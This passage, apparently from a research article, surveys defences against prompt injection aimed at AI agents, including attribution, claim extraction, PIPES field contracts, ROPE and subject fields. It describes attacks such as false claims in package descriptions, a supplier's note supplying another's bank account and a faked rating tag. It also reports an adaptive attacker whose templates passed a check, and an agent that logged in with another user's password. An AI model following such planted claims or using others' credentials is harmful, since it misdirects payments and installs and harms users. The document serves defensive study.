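A language model also read the agents' replies and recorded their choices. People rechecked samples from some experiments and agreed closely with the model's records, but nobody rechecked the honest-text test or the comparison of defences.

### Telling the model who is speaking

A simpler remedy would be to keep the sentence and tell the model who wrote it. Louck and colleagues tried three versions of this on the 72 attacks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had followed all of them when it had no defence:

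| What the model saw | Attacks that succeeded, of 72 |
|---|---|
| The description as a quotation from its publisher | 72 |
| The same, with a warning that nobody had verified it | 51 |
| The sentence in brackets, with a note not to base the choice on it | 3 |
| The description without the sentence | 0 |

With the first version, the model repeated that the publisher had made the claim and then treated the claim as established. The bracketed note worked much better, but it failed in the three remaining cases because the model mistook it for a warning from the registry about the honest package. The note also changed honest choices slightly more often than removal did. These results come from one model, and a model that resists the attack better might also make better use of the quotation.

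### How reliable extraction is

The team ran two extractors, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.7-Flash, on the same 600 honest pairs. One flagged six and the other four, which are similar rates, but they agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. A company could expect a few false alarms with either model, but it couldn't rely on any particular flag. The figures are small because honest descriptions rarely mention competitors.

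Dates caused more trouble. Louck and colleagues tested a second check that, unlike the admissibility rule, depends on a claim's value, which it compares with a field in the registry. When a sentence gave a limit, such as no releases after a certain date, the check found all 40 conflicts and raised one false alarm in 40 honest cases. When the date was a point in time, it found only 25 of 40 conflicts and raised 21 false alarms. If a description mentions only a month, the extractor still has to pick a day, which is typically about two weeks off.

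They also told an attacking model everything about the check and had it write templates to get past it. Of its 30 templates, 27 passed every time. The team then used 29 of the templates in 348 decisions, only 6 of which changed. It was easy to pass the check but hard to do so with a claim that still persuaded the agent. Louck and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a better template.

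Even a correctly extracted name can refer to the wrong thing. The check flagged the honest package `@size-limit/file` because it mistook part of the name for a reference to another package. *Standing, Not Truth* also describes the opposite problem, in which a project has different names in two registries, so the system may not recognise a claim about it. People's names can also be ambiguous. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's memory held facts from ten conversations, and some speakers shared a name. For questions about these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by conversation partner lowered this to 30.1%.

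Privacy policies provide a larger test of extraction, because they state both whom data is about and what an organisation uses it for. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, used GPT-5.1 to turn the policies of 10,000 websites into structured records. For a sample of the extracted statements, a person filled in the same fields without seeing the model's answers:

| Field | Person and model agreed |
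|---|---|
| Whom a piece of collected data is about | 96 of 100 |
| Whom a stated practice applies to | 330 of 400 |
| Purpose of collecting or processing data | 74 of 100 |
| Purposes of sharing data | 52 of 100 |

Where they disagreed, a second person chose the better answer without knowing which was the model's. This person showed no significant preference for either's answers in any of the four fields, so much of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity in the policies rather than from the model. A policy may say, for instance, that the company shares data to measure how well its advertising works, which could count as marketing, research or both. Both people had co-written the study, and other readers might have disagreed more.

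The 96% for subjects partly reflects an easy task. About 95% of the extracted data concerns the website's direct users, so a model that always answered "the user" would also have scored well. The possible answers were broad categories such as customers, job applicants or household members, whereas the finance agent has to distinguish supplier A from supplier B. The low agreement on purposes is a good reason to have authors declare them instead of inferring them from prose later.

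Some statements have several subjects. Tang and colleagues quote a policy under which an order form may contain the customer's card details and someone else's delivery details. Supplier A might also write, "B and I now share account 318." This makes one claim about A, which is admissible, and one about B, which is not. The extractor has to produce two tuples. If the system then removes the whole sentence, it also deletes A's legitimate statement about itself.

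### Limiting what a field may assert

The admissibility rule accepts everything that speakers claim about themselves, so it does not stop ToolHijacker, a published attack in which the attacker optimises the description of its own tool so that agents choose it. The standing check failed to stop one of the 131 attacks for the same reason. That attack's description contained a second sentence in which the publisher praised its own package, and this was enough to sway the model.

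The PIPES defence (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) covers some claims of this kind. *PIPES* gives the example of a user who wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform rates Honest Bowl at 4.5 and Attacker Noodles at 3.9. Restaurants can write their own tags, and the owner of Attacker Noodles writes one giving its platform rating as 4.9. The admissibility rule would accept this claim because the owner is making it about their own restaurant.

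PIPES gives each field of a tool's output a contract that specifies what the field may assert. A restaurant's tags may describe its food, but they may not set the platform's data or state facts about another restaurant. Before the agent sees the text in a field, a language model checks that text against the contract. Text from a less trusted source also may not contradict data from a more trusted one. The tag breaks both rules, and as with standing, it would violate its contract even if the rating were correct.

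Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so a fixed contract for them would exclude very little. PIPES instead uses the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, an email from another sender that contains a code is suspect.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an attacking model that could make ten attempts at each goal and see the defence's reasoning after each failure. PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Without an attack, both agents' task completion rates rose by about two percentage points. The attacker could change only one field at a time, and the team wrote the contracts because the tools had none. They expect tool developers to publish contracts, so the results would depend on how carefully the developers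 write them.

The contract for the finance register's notes field could allow delivery arrangements and exclude all bank details. A's note about B would then fail without the monitor having to identify what the note is about. A would enter its own account number in a separate field. But PIPES does not check whether a permitted value is true, so it would accept a wrong number there.

Two other designs limit authority in related ways. AuthorityFlow, from *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), specifies which facts each piece of text may determine in the current task. Authority over one fact does not extend to other facts from the same source. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which concerns agents that serve several people, gives authority over a person only to that person's own statements. This is close to the first condition of the admissibility rule, but it applies only to the agent's users, not to every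 subject a text might mention.

### Setting the subject when the data is written

The company can avoid most of this extraction by using a form. When A edits its record, the login identifies the speaker, the record identifies the subject, the field name gives the predicate, and A types the value. The monitor then has the whole tuple without interpreting any prose. If the company also bars free text from supplying account numbers, A's note about B has no effect on payments.

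*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that similarly relies on structure, although it has no subject field. For most sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, ROPE accepts only what appears in the user's request, in content from an authenticated source that the user named, or in a protected field of the user's own records. In an order history, for example, the order number is trusted but the seller's description is not. The software that labels content as trusted or untrusted never reads the text, so rewording an attack cannot change its label. On the AgentDyn benchmark, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded with any of four older models, and the agents kept up to 84% of their usual task completion.

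The main drawback is that ROPE refuses correct values that appear only in ordinary text. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE can't distinguish this number from one that an attacker might have inserted, so it blocks the payment. The same problem caused 83 of the 96 failures in which ROPE blocked a call when there was no attack. In another ten, the value was a phrase, such as an event title, that the agent had worded differently. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms give items like events fixed identifiers, which would also help when two suppliers have similar names.

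The monitor has to enforce the subject field, because showing it to the model is not enough. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) describes an agent that worked for a user called Denise and had the password of another user, Norman, in its memory. When the record had a tag naming Norman as the owner, the agent logged in as Norman. A note tying the password to its owner worked better. The agent kept Denise's username, failed to log in with Norman's password and then retrieved Denise's. *HabitusMem* (2026) reports that an explicit status field makes a restriction available to the agent but does not guarantee that the agent will obey it.

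Some memory systems have a subject field that a model fills in, as in *Belief Memory* (2026). The model still has to extract the subject, but it does this only once, when the data is stored, and the data's author may be around to correct it. A less formal method is to write each fact so that it makes sense by itself. *DyadMem* (2026) has such a rule, because nobody can tell who "his" refers to in "his plan" without the rest of the conversation.

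For the finance register, a model could suggest the subject of each note for the author to confirm. This takes a few seconds for a new note, but the company would also have to go through its old records, and most of the emails its agent reads come from people who will never fill in a form. The company should probably require the subject field for account numbers and a few other sensitive facts, and use extraction for the rest. As with purposes, it would have to decide who may set or change the subject.

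### Joining standing with purpose

Standing and purpose are different relations. Standing concerns who may make a claim about whom, while purpose concerns what somebody may use the data for. None of the systems described so far checks both, so joining them is a proposal, and its costs are unknown. It would add one condition to the purpose-binding rule:

> Every claim that the action relies on must be admissible.

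Suppose the user asks the agent to pay supplier B, and the agent proposes one of these account numbers:

| Account number | Purpose check | Standing check |
|---|---|---|
| B's number, which B entered for `finance/pay` | Passes | Passes |
| A test account, which a finance employee entered for `finance/test` | Fails | Passes |
| B's supposed number, from A's note for `finance/pay` | Passes | Fails |
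| C's number, which C entered for `finance/pay` | Passes | Passes |

Neither check catches the mistake in the last row, because C is entitled to state its own account number. With a subject field, the monitor can also compare the subject of the account number with the payee in the user's request. It then blocks the payment because C is not B.

The checks may also have to run at different times. Just before a bank transfer, the monitor can check the standing of whoever supplied the account number. A check at that point doesn't work for the choice of a package. When the agent proposes installing poolwarden, the name comes from poolwarden's own entry, and its publisher is entitled to state it. The false claim about connreef influenced the choice but doesn't appear in the call, so the system has to remove it before the model reads the description.
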